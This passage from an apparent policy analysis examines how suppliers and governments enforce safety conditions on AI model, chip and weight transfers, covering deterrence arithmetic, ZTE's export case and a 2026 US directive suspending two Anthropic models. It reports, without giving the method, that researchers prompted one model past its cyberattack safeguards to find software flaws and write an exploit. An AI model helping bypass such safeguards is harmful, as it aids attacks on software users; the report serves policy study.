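*W* is the value of access compared with the recipient's next best choice. If a competitor's model is almost as good, losing access does the recipient little harm beyond the trouble of switching. *W* also falls as the contract runs out. Suppose the $1 billion is spread evenly over five years. If the chance of detection is one in four, the remaining access must be worth at least $800 million for the threat of withdrawal to deter the resale, so after the first year that threat is too weak by itself. If the supplier can also collect $300 million, the two threats together are enough until two and a half years remain. The gain from reselling may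 shrink over time too, which would make resale easier to deter. A supplier should still avoid returning the recipient's escrow in stages, because the escrow is most needed as a deterrent near the end of the term.

A recent American export case provides figures for the money test. Mondaq's *DOJ’s National Security Division Announces First Declination* describes a Germany-based engineering company that sold more than $70 million of sensors and software to a restricted Chinese technology company and its affiliates without the necessary American licence. It made about $11.4 million in profit before tax. In June 2026 it agreed to surrender that profit and pay a fine of $36.2 million, with part of the surrendered profit counting towards the fine, so it pays between $36.2 million and $47.6 million in all. A payment in that range deters an $11.4 million gain only if the chance of detection is at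 least 24% at the top of the range, or 32% at the bottom.

Few hidden breaches are likely to be that easy to detect. But the company had reported itself, and it would presumably have paid more if it had waited for investigators to find the breach. According to Mondaq, the company's compliance staff were also poorly equipped to advise on the rule it broke. A larger fine does little to deter a company that doesn't realise it is breaking a rule, which is another reason to make safety conditions easy to apply.

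Calder's case shows how a supplier that can't switch off a copy it has handed over can use other transfers to deter a leak. At a one-in-four chance of detection, the agreed $4 million gave Calder an expected loss of $1 million, less than the $2 million it saved on a licence. But Calder also uses the API and the hosted deployment. Suppose losing them would cost it $6 million. If the contract lets Northmere withdraw both because of a leak of the weights, Calder's expected loss rises to $2.5 million, which is more than it saved. The contract should reserve withdrawal for deliberate breaches, since it would also punish office staff who never touched the weights.

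### Acting before the breach is certain

A supplier that suspects an attack usually has to decide before it can prove anything. Let *q* be the chance that the breach is real, *H* the harm that a suspension would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of a wrongful stop. The supplier should suspend access if

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

The left side is the expected benefit of stopping a real breach, and the right side is the expected cost of stopping an innocent recipient. If *H* is $500 million and *C* is $50 million, the two sides are equal when *q* is 50/550, or about 9%, and a suspension is justified whenever *q* is higher than that.

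A recipient may find this threshold shockingly low. If a supplier suspended many customers on evidence that barely met it, about ten in eleven would be innocent. The supplier should therefore reduce *C*, the harm from a mistaken suspension, for example by restricting only part of the access or finishing its inquiry in two days instead of seven. This makes early action fairer and easier to justify.

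For minor breaches, the same calculation rules out a suspension. If a missing monthly list could lead to only $100,000 of harm and a wrongful stop would still cost $50 million, the supplier would need to be 99.8% sure. Even then, an agreed sum would probably be enough.

A supplier that counts only its own losses may reach a very different answer. Most of the $500 million would fall on hospitals and other outsiders. If the supplier expected to bear only $20 million of it but would have to pay the full $50 million for a wrongful stop, it would wait until it was more than 71% sure. If the contract instead excuses the supplier from paying for its mistakes, it can suspend customers on weak evidence at their expense. A fair compromise is to limit what the supplier owes for a suspension it had reasonable grounds to order, and to make it pay in full if it had none.

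Permanent termination needs stronger evidence than suspension. A recipient can catch up after losing access for a week, but if it loses access for good, it may have to rebuild its products and may lose customers in the meantime. Termination also adds less benefit, because the suspension already prevents the immediate harm. If ending the contract would avoid another $100 million of harm in later years, and ending it wrongly would cost $400 million, the threshold for termination is 80%. A suspension also gives the assessor time to examine the logs, so Northmere may know much more by the end of the week, before it decides whether to terminate.

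The hardest part is estimating *q* and *H*. Nobody has good statistics on how often an odd pattern in a customer's logs turns out to be an attack, and a supplier can justify almost any decision by choosing a large enough *H*. Northmere should write down both estimates, with reasons, before it acts. If Calder later claims the suspension was a pretext, that record will be better evidence than a calculation prepared for the trial.

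### Threats the recipient doesn't believe

Both deterrence formulas assume that the supplier will act once it detects a breach. If the software company thinks there is only an even chance that the supplier would close its account, the expected loss from API withdrawal falls from $250 million to $125 million, and reselling becomes worthwhile. For deterrence to work in this example, the company has to believe there is at least an 80% chance that the supplier would act.

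A supplier's threat to end a deal loses credibility if doing so would hurt the supplier more than ignoring the breach. Ending Anthropic's lease, for example, would cost SpaceX more than $1 billion a month in rent, and Anthropic knows that. A supplier may also have promised its lenders that the income will continue, or fear that a competitor will immediately take the customer.

The simplest remedy is to threaten a smaller penalty. A supplier that would never give up a customer worth $1 billion a year may well be willing to block that customer's security work for two weeks. Having many customers also helps, because the supplier can bear the loss of one and wants the others to see that it enforces its terms.

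The supplier can also give up some control over the decision. If an independent assessor can order the suspension, the supplier's sales staff can't talk the supplier out of acting. A decryption key that expires unless the supplier renews it has a similar effect, because access ends if the supplier does nothing. But the less discretion the supplier has, the harder it is to correct a mistake, so these arrangements suit short suspensions better than termination.

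A threat to claim money is usually more credible than a threat to unwind the transfer, because the supplier gains by carrying it out. Customers may also come to treat a notice of withdrawal as the start of a negotiation, especially after OpenAI let its cutoff date for Cursor pass and then signed a new agreement. A supplier may still hesitate to claim $4 million from a customer that spends $4 million a year and could leave. Escrow helps if the assessor's certificate releases the money automatically.

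### How the remedies worked on ZTE

The US Commerce Department tried both remedies on ZTE, a Chinese phone and telecoms network maker that depended on American parts. ZTE had broken American export rules by supplying networks in Iran and shipping equipment to North Korea, and had destroyed evidence to hide it. In March 2017 it admitted 380 violations and agreed to civil and criminal penalties of about $1.19 billion.

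That settlement combined a financial penalty with a threat to withdraw access to American technology. The department's share of the penalties was $661 million, of which it suspended $300 million for seven years. It also suspended a seven-year denial order, which would bar ZTE from buying or using American goods, software and technology covered by the export rules. Either the suspended penalty or the order could take effect if ZTE broke the rules again or failed to tell the department the truth.

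In two letters, one sent before the settlement and one after, ZTE lied about how it had disciplined 39 employees involved in the violations. In February 2018 the department asked for their pay records. ZTE then admitted that it had never sent the promised letters of reprimand and had paid 2016 bonuses to all but one of the employees concerned. The department activated the denial order on 15 April, about ten weeks after requesting the records.

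The department explained its reasons in the order, published in the Federal Register (2018). It could have demanded the suspended $300 million instead, but it concluded that this was unlikely to reform ZTE if $892 million in penalties had not made the company honest. This is a direct argument for choosing withdrawal over money, and it is persuasive when the recipient has already paid a large penalty and then lied.

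ZTE asked why it would risk a $300 million fine, and a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company", just to avoid sending reprimands and cutting some bonuses. The question was a good one under the deterrence test, because even if the lie had saved ZTE $3 million, a 1% chance of a $300 million fine would have cancelled the gain, before counting the ban. The department replied that ZTE had taken illogical risks throughout the investigation and that being irrational did not make its conduct any less of a violation.

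A plausible explanation is that the people who decided to lie wouldn't personally suffer the consequences. A manager who protects colleagues' bonuses keeps their goodwill, while shareholders and thousands of other employees suffer if the company collapses. The managers may also have thought that nobody in Washington would check. Passing the deterrence test therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will comply. A supplier also needs to deter the individuals involved, for example by requiring a named officer to certify compliance or by barring whoever caused a breach from further access.

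The ban worked fast. In May, ZTE told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its "major operating activities" had ceased, although it still had enough cash (DW, *Chinese telecoms giant ZTE fears collapse*). *Too Many Jobs in China Lost* (Meyer, 2018) explains that ZTE couldn't make its products without parts from companies such as Qualcomm and Intel, and its stock of them had run out. The United States couldn't take back parts it had already sold, but a manufacturer that needs new parts every week loses almost everything when deliveries stop, so *r* in the formula was close to 1. A data centre full of working AI processors would be much less vulnerable to the same ban, because it could run them for years.

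President Trump then intervened, writing on 13 May that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business and that the Commerce Department had been given instructions. The department had earlier insisted that the ban had nothing to do with trade negotiations. Meyer reports that Kevin Wolf, the former official who had launched the case, told the Financial Times he was "speechless". The ban also cost ZTE's American suppliers their sales, so the United States, like a private supplier, was giving up revenue to enforce its rules.

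The department and ZTE signed a new settlement in June. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* required ZTE to pay another $1 billion within 60 days and place $400 million in escrow at an American bank within 90. After ZTE had met both requirements, the bureau's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) ended the 89-day ban on 13 July.

In announcing the result, the Commerce Department (2018) described "three interlocking elements", and each one strengthens a different part of the deterrence test:

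| Element of the 2018 settlement | How it works | What it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| New suspended denial order | The department can impose a ten-year ban if ZTE breaks the agreement during a ten-year probation | The value ZTE stands to lose (*r* × *W*) |
| $400 million in escrow | The bank must pay as soon as it receives the department's order | The money the department can collect (*A*) |
| Outside compliance coordinator | The department chooses the coordinator, who has a staff of at least six and access to ZTE's records, all at ZTE's expense | The chance of detection (*p*) |

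The agreement also required ZTE to replace both companies' entire boards within 30 days, and to dismiss everyone at or above the rank of senior vice president along with any other officer responsible for the misconduct. Its chief executive and chief legal officer had to certify compliance in regular audit reports, under penalty of perjury. These terms addressed the lie about discipline much more directly than another fine would have.

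Northmere could copy the escrow, the outside monitor and the officers' certificates. It shouldn't copy ZTE's waiver of any appeal against a future ban, which a well-advised commercial recipient would refuse. The waiver makes enforcement faster, but it leaves nobody to correct the department's mistakes.

Withdrawal also got the department more money than the penalty clause would have. Under the 2017 settlement, the department could demand only the suspended $300 million. ZTE agreed to pay more than three times as much, and put another $400 million at risk, once it had lost its suppliers. A private supplier that has lawfully suspended access can likewise ask for a larger escrow or better monitoring before restoring it. If the supplier had no right to suspend access, the recipient may later argue that it signed the new terms under duress.

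Whether the new terms made ZTE comply is still uncertain. Freifeld and Lynch (2025), in *China’s ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US*, reported that the Justice Department was investigating alleged bribery by ZTE in South America and elsewhere, and that the company might pay more than $1 billion to settle. One of their sources said the Commerce Department was reviewing whether the alleged bribery violated the 2018 agreement. ZTE said it opposed all corruption and was communicating with the Justice Department. The most recent alleged bribe was in 2018, so the allegations may be weak evidence of how the company behaved under the monitor.

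The ban remains a threat to ZTE. Freifeld and Lynch point out that the United States could reinstate it, and that ZTE still buys from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD. But ZTE also knows that a president once stepped in to help it within a month of the ban. A president would have less reason to block the use of the escrow, because activating it would cost American suppliers nothing, but could still tell the department to leave the money alone.

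### Matching the remedy to the transfer and the breach

Northmere's response to Calder should depend on what the manager passed on and why. If the manager shared an API key, Northmere can cancel it at once, claim ordinary damages and leave everyone else's access in place. If the manager passed on a copy of the weights, Northmere should claim the agreed sum and have an assessor watch the subcontractor delete the files. If the manager was careless and Calder reported the leak as soon as its security team knew, Northmere would gain little by ending the whole contract. If Calder's directors approved the transfer to save $2 million, the most effective things Northmere can withdraw are the API and the hosted deployment.

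The table below applies where the contract contains the necessary rights. "Careless" means a serious but unintentional lapse, such as a leaked key or a copy on an unlisted machine. The last column covers deliberate breaches, such as secret resale, and any use that puts outsiders in immediate danger.

| Form of transfer | Late or incomplete paperwork | Careless security breach | Deliberate breach or danger to outsiders |
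|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Charge the agreed daily sum; keep access open | Suspend the affected keys and restore access after the fix; claim proven losses | Suspend the account at once and revoke it when the assessor confirms the breach; claim money for harm already done |
| Compute lease | Charge the agreed daily sum; keep the machines running | Isolate the affected machines; leave the rest running | Block outgoing transfers, stop the work and hold the weights; end the lease on confirmation; use escrow if weights have already left |
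| Hosted deployment | Charge the agreed daily sum; obtain missing logs from the host | Have the host suspend the affected logins; charge for the inspection | Have the host stop the model; revoke on confirmation; add the agreed sum if anyone copied the weights |
| Chip sale | Charge the agreed daily sum | Hold back the next delivery until the buyer fixes the problem | Refuse further orders and support; rely mainly on escrow or a bond, unless the buyer needs constant deliveries |
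| Full copy of the weights | Charge the agreed daily sum; keep support so that reports continue | Charge the agreed sum; supervise deletion of the stray copy; keep support | Collect from escrow or a bond; seek an injunction and supervised deletion; withdraw any API or hosted access under the same contract |

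## When a government sets the conditions

Northmere can enforce only the conditions that Calder accepted, but a government can impose conditions on a transfer between two private companies even if neither wants them. It can enforce those conditions with fines, prison sentences and trade bans. For AI, the United States does this mainly through export controls, which require a company to get permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

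### How the United States enforces an export licence

Suppose Calder, a British company, wants 2,000 advanced Nvidia processors for a new data centre in Malaysia. The seller has to apply for an American export licence, naming the buyer, the site and the intended use. BIS can refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions. For example, it might require the processors to stay at that site, forbid companies from listed countries to use them, and ask for a report on the processors' location every six months.

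The seller holds the licence and must pass the conditions on in writing to everyone they bind. Calder has no contract with the American government, but it breaks American law if it ignores a condition addressed to it.

Information in a licence application counts as a continuing statement, so whoever gave it must tell BIS if an important fact changes. If Calder stated that it would have no Chinese customers and then signs one, it has to report this even if BIS doesn't ask. The rules generally don't require a company to report a past breach, but doing so usually lowers the penalty. A company that knows a shipment was illegal can't keep servicing or resell the goods without permission.

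BIS can suspend or revoke a licence without notice and without giving the holder time to fix a violation, and it generally owes no damages if it makes a mistake. Revocation stops further shipments, but the processors already in Malaysia keep running, so for those BIS has to rely on the threat of punishment.

The civil fine for each violation can reach about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. BIS usually doesn't have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the rules. If Calder's processors cost $60 million, the maximum fine is $120 million, and the contract rule against penalties doesn't apply to that fine. A deliberate breach is also a crime, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals. According to a US Department of Justice court complaint, the offence covers wilful violations of any regulation, order or licence under the Act. In the complaint,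 the department also asks for a warrant to seize property, a power that is useful when the property is chips.

The most severe sanction is a denial order of the kind that stopped ZTE's production in 2018. It binds the company and also bars everyone else from supplying it with anything covered by the export rules. In an emergency, BIS can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days without first hearing the company's side or trying milder sanctions.

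### What the United States controls in late 2026

| What the recipient gets | When a licence is needed |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | For delivery to about 45 countries, and for delivery anywhere to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo |
| Remote use of those chips | When a data centre anywhere gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power |
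| A copy of closed model weights | No longer needed for the weights as such |
| Use of a model through an API | Not generally needed, but Commerce required a licence for two models in June 2026 |

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them in another country. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and calls the new rule restricting remote access a significant change of policy.

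The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will give companies from the restricted countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 processors. The data centre that Anthropic first rented from SpaceX has nearly 300 times as many processors.

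Several provisions close obvious ways around the limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't split a Chinese customer's work between sites to stay below the threshold. The rule also covers a customer from another country that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf, but it exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content.

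The rule also gives the American government some control over chips after their sale, which an ordinary chip seller lacks. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that processors already installed abroad can require a licence if the operator starts renting them to a restricted company. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. A seller that ships without a licence must warn the buyer about these limits and obtain details of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide these details, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. Northmere's logging clause could treat missing records similarly.

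BIS may not have the authority to do all this. According to WilmerHale, BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access. This implies that BIS thought it needed a new law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The interim rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027.

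It also removed the only American export control written specifically for model weights. The Biden administration had introduced that control in January 2025, in the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), it covered closed weights trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and required a licence for every destination. Published weights were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best published one. BIS believed that no model met the threshold at the time.

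The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026. A developer can therefore sell a copy of its closed weights to a customer in most countries without a licence specifically for the weights, although it still can't supply people under sanctions or help anyone build weapons. This is odd because Calder needs a licence to receive chips in Malaysia but may not need one to receive a frontier model there, even though chips are much easier to recover than weights.

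### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Commerce can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for transfers that the published rules allow without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic one that covered foreign nationals everywhere.

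Anthropic had released two versions of the same model three days earlier. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. It had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

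Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it as requiring Anthropic to get an individual licence "until further notice" before exporting or transferring either model, including through "deemed exports". Under American rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, so the letter applied to a French student in Boston as well as to a company in Paris. It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, who may have included people needed to fix the safeguards.

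Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, report that the letter warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both accounts can be true, because the letter could name a category of risk required by the regulation without giving the facts behind it.

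The letter arrived at 5:21 pm in Washington on a Friday and took effect immediately. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. A subscription or API key doesn't show a user's citizenship, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check it in real time. It therefore turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

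Company staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions. On 23 June, Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech sued the US government. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers. The government lifted the restrictions a week after the lawsuit, and there appears to have been no ruling.

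Mythos 5 returned first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a 26 June letter in which Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that over 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

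Mythos 5 came back before the model with more safeguards, probably because it had a small group of known users, so Commerce could approve organisations by name and stop considering each employee's nationality. A supplier that verifies its customers in advance may therefore be able to comply with a sudden order without cutting everyone off.

In a third letter, on 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 went back online on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, agreed that the company's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

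Lutnick's letter, as Spencer Fane summarises it, based the withdrawal on three commitments. Anthropic would search for security risks and fix them on its own initiative, cooperate with the government on standards for releasing these and later models, and tell it about malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement was more specific:

- **Early access.** Government partners can test models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release.
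- **Information.** Anthropic will promptly notify officials of significant ways around its safeguards and of significant patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes.
- **Resources.** It will provide dedicated staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- **A shared standard.** It will work with the government and competitors on voluntary rules for security and evaluation.

### Whether the stop was justified

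The government had some reason for alarm. Anthropic itself claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards, and a reputable company had just reported a way around them. If that report was the first sign of a wider failure, hundreds of millions of people might soon have had access to those abilities. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) adds that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns.

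A request might not have been enough. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Axios reports that the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. On this view, the order worked, because within 18 days the public had a better safeguard and the government had promises of earlier access and faster reports.

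Critics answer that the order prevented very little harm. Anthropic tried the technique from Amazon's report on other models and found that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, turning off Fable 5 prevents almost no harm, even if the bypass is certain.

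Those tests came from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, and they covered only the technique in the report. They don't rule out that someone could have extended it to reach the full abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's stronger evidence is that its own staff, government testers and private organisations together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before release without finding a bypass that worked broadly. A person close to the company told Freifeld and Shepardson that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, the government changed its mind within three days because of what seems to have been a minor finding.

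The order's design is harder to defend than its motive. The danger was that someone would use the model for an attack, but the order restricted users by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check citizenship, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a German hospital's security team lost it. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic had no narrower way to comply.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that covers military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for fearing such users, but says a worldwide ban that applied to every foreigner,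 whatever their purpose, was unprecedented.

Mayer Brown also questions whether access to a hosted model is an export, since the customer never receives the weights. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Even so, a customer or developer can't easily challenge such an order, because Congress exempted most actions under the 2018 Act from the usual court review of agency decisions. A challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

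The most serious objection is that Anthropic had no published test for how unsafe a model has to be before the government can stop it, or for what would get the model back. In their letter, the House members asked for the technical evaluations, the criteria for lifting the order and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

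Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation on frontier models and, as Spencer Fane quotes it, disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, which led some observers to suspect retaliation. The evidence doesn't establish whether they were right, and it is hard to tell whether an order is retaliatory when its reasons and criteria are unpublished.

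Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it acts under a statute and follows a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how the state should use this power. Officials who feared an imminent attack could reasonably have stopped Fable 5 for a few days, but an order with no end date was much harder to justify. A statute could require prompt reasons and set an expiry date, as Northmere's suspension clause does, and it could also let the developer appeal.

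Such a statute would also need a way to measure how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has proposed a scale and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. The government could reasonably want someone other than developers to choose the cutoff.

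### If Anthropic breaks its commitments

The 30 June letter reserves the department's right to impose the licence requirement again if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments or if "circumstances change". Under the second ground, Commerce doesn't have to prove a breach. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for bringing the requirement back and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

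Breaking a commitment probably wouldn't lead to a fine by itself. Lutnick had withdrawn the licence requirement, so the commitments aren't conditions of a licence, and a general promise to address security risks proactively is too vague to be a good basis for a penalty. But if Commerce brought the requirement back, Anthropic could face the Act's fines and criminal penalties for supplying a foreign user without a licence. A knowingly false statement to the government about Anthropic's compliance could also be a crime.

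The most likely sequence is therefore a private warning, then another letter and another shutdown. The threat is credible because the government has already carried it out once with little harm to itself. Most of the harm fell on Anthropic, its customers and their users. Customers can do little to prevent a repeat, because they aren't parties to the commitments and may not know when Anthropic has broken one. They can only prepare for it with clauses in their own contracts on suspension and events beyond the supplier's control.

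The threat would be much weaker if Anthropic had sold copies of the weights. A new letter could forbid further copies and support, but foreign customers would keep a working model.

### Fines and forced sales under foreign-investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. It often approves a deal if the companies sign a mitigation agreement, which might restrict the foreign owner's access to sensitive data and require an outside monitor. If a foreign fund bought a large stake in Northmere, an agreement could bar the fund's staff from seeing the model weights.

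T-Mobile, the American phone company controlled by Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed a mitigation agreement in 2018 as part of its planned merger with Sprint. CFIUS later found that in 2020 and 2021 T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and had failed to report some of the incidents promptly, which delayed the committee's investigation. CFIUS fined T-Mobile $60 million and made the case public in August 2024. T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger and said the information, from a small number of law enforcement requests, had never left the law enforcement community.

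The case is a useful precedent for incident-reporting duties, because CFIUS treated late reports as a breach even though T-Mobile denied that any data had reached outsiders. A private supplier in the same position would have struggled to prove a loss. But the $60 million fine was less than three days of T-Mobile's 2023 profit. CFIUS has since raised the maximum fine for breaking newer agreements to $5 million per violation or the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and in some cases it can use other measures of value.

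A forced sale is the more powerful sanction, but a breach alone is not enough to justify one. If a company intentionally breaks an important term and no other remedy is adequate, CFIUS can reopen its review and refer the deal to the President, who can order the foreign owner to sell. Northmere might copy this approach for permanent termination, but it needs a faster power to suspend access.

Even a presidential order may not produce a sale on time. In 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui, a Chinese company, to sell its interests in Jupiter Systems, an American supplier of video equipment, within 120 days. PYMNTS reports that CFIUS extended the deadline twice, to 3 February 2026, and that the government then sued, alleging that the companies hadn't completed the sale. Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report* describes the lawsuit as the first in a federal court to enforce a CFIUS order. Trump issued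 the order after a review of the purchase, not because of a breach of a mitigation agreement.

A forced sale restores American ownership of the company, but it can't erase what the foreign owner has learned. If the fund's engineers had copied Northmere's weights before the sale, the fund would lose its shares but could still have the model. A mitigation agreement for an AI developer should therefore deny the investor access to the weights from the first day.

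### The right to take back nuclear material

American companies can export reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that have a cooperation agreement with the United States under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Many of these agreements' conditions resemble those on AI transfers. The recipient has to guard the material, use it only for peaceful purposes and accept safeguards (inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency). It also needs American consent to transfer the material to anyone else, enrich it or reprocess it to extract plutonium.

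Section 123 also requires a right of return, which lets the United States demand its nuclear material and equipment back if the recipient explodes a nuclear device, or ends or breaks its agreement on international safeguards. The right also covers material made with what the United States supplied, such as plutonium produced in an American reactor, much as Northmere's deletion clause covers fine-tuned models. Agreements with the recognised nuclear-weapon states don't have to include this right.

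The United States appears never to have used this right. Congress made it a standard requirement in 1978, partly in response to India's nuclear test of 1974. India had made the plutonium for that test in a Canadian-supplied reactor, using heavy water from the United States. Since 1978, no country covered by the right appears to have tested a nuclear device or ended its safeguards while its agreement was in force. India tested again in 1998, but its agreement with the United States had expired five years earlier. The lack of use is weak evidence about whether the right deters partners, since few of them may have wanted a bomb.

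The United States has used milder remedies. After the 1978 law, it stopped sending fuel to India's Tarapur power station, which American companies had built, because India would not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. France took over the supply in the early 1980s, and the used American fuel stayed in India. Withdrawal had little lasting effect once another country supplied the fuel. Withdrawing an AI model would also have little lasting effect if the recipient could easily switch to a competitor's.

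A forced return would also be slow and expensive. Used fuel is so radioactive that it needs heavy shielding, and a power station is hard to ship. The cooperation agreement the United States signed with India in 2008 requires a country exercising the right of return to consider the effect on the other's electricity supply and to pay fair market value for what it takes. Paying for returned chips would also make sense, because a recipient that expects compensation has less reason to hide them.

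Returns do work when both sides want them. Since 1996 the United States has taken back used fuel from research reactors in many countries to keep bomb-makers from getting it. Once a fuel rod is shipped back, the recipient no longer has it. Inspectors can also measure the mass of the returned uranium and compare it with the records. A recipient that keeps some back has to explain the shortfall, and it can't replace the missing uranium without a mine or another supplier.

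Copied weights have none of these properties. Calder could return a disk but keep a copy of the model, and no measurement of the disk would reveal it. Calder could then make a thousand more copies at almost no cost. The nuclear right of return has the same limit, since a supplier can recover a reactor but not the skills of the engineers who ran it.

Chips are much more like uranium than model weights are, because they have serial numbers, an inspector can count them, and a recipient that returns them can no longer use them. The United States could make it a condition of an export licence that the recipient return the chips after a serious breach. For weights, it would have to act before the transfer, for example by allowing foreign customers to use a model only on machines that the developer can switch off.

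## When the recipient is a government

Governments both regulate access to models and buy it, and they are the hardest recipients to hold to a safety condition. Suppose a defence ministry, rather than Calder, has a copy of Northmere's weights and has promised not to use them for mass surveillance. The ministry runs the model on a classified network, so Northmere's assessor can't visit without a security clearance, which only the ministry's own government can grant. An official who told Northmere about a breach might be committing a crime.

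### Limits on suing a state

Secrecy can defeat a lawsuit as well as an inspection. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies challenged the US Navy's cancellation of their contract for a stealth aircraft. They argued that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology, but the courts couldn't examine that defence without exposing military secrets. The Supreme Court therefore let neither side recover money from the other. A supplier that suspected secret misuse of its model could face the same obstacle.

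Under the principle of sovereign immunity, a state can also decide how far anyone may sue it. The United States allows claims for breach of contract, but the court that hears most of the large ones can generally only award money, not order an agency to keep its promise. If weights qualified for copyright and the government copied them without permission, a federal statute would again limit the owner to compensation. The federal trade secrets statute exempts otherwise lawful government activity. In Britain, the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets a court declare what a contract requires of the government, but not grant an injunction or specific performance in an ordinary civil claim.

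The government's promise is therefore protected by what Calabresi and Melamed called a liability rule, so the government can break it and pay damages. It would probably pay very little, because unlawful surveillance harms the people under surveillance and costs Northmere almost nothing.

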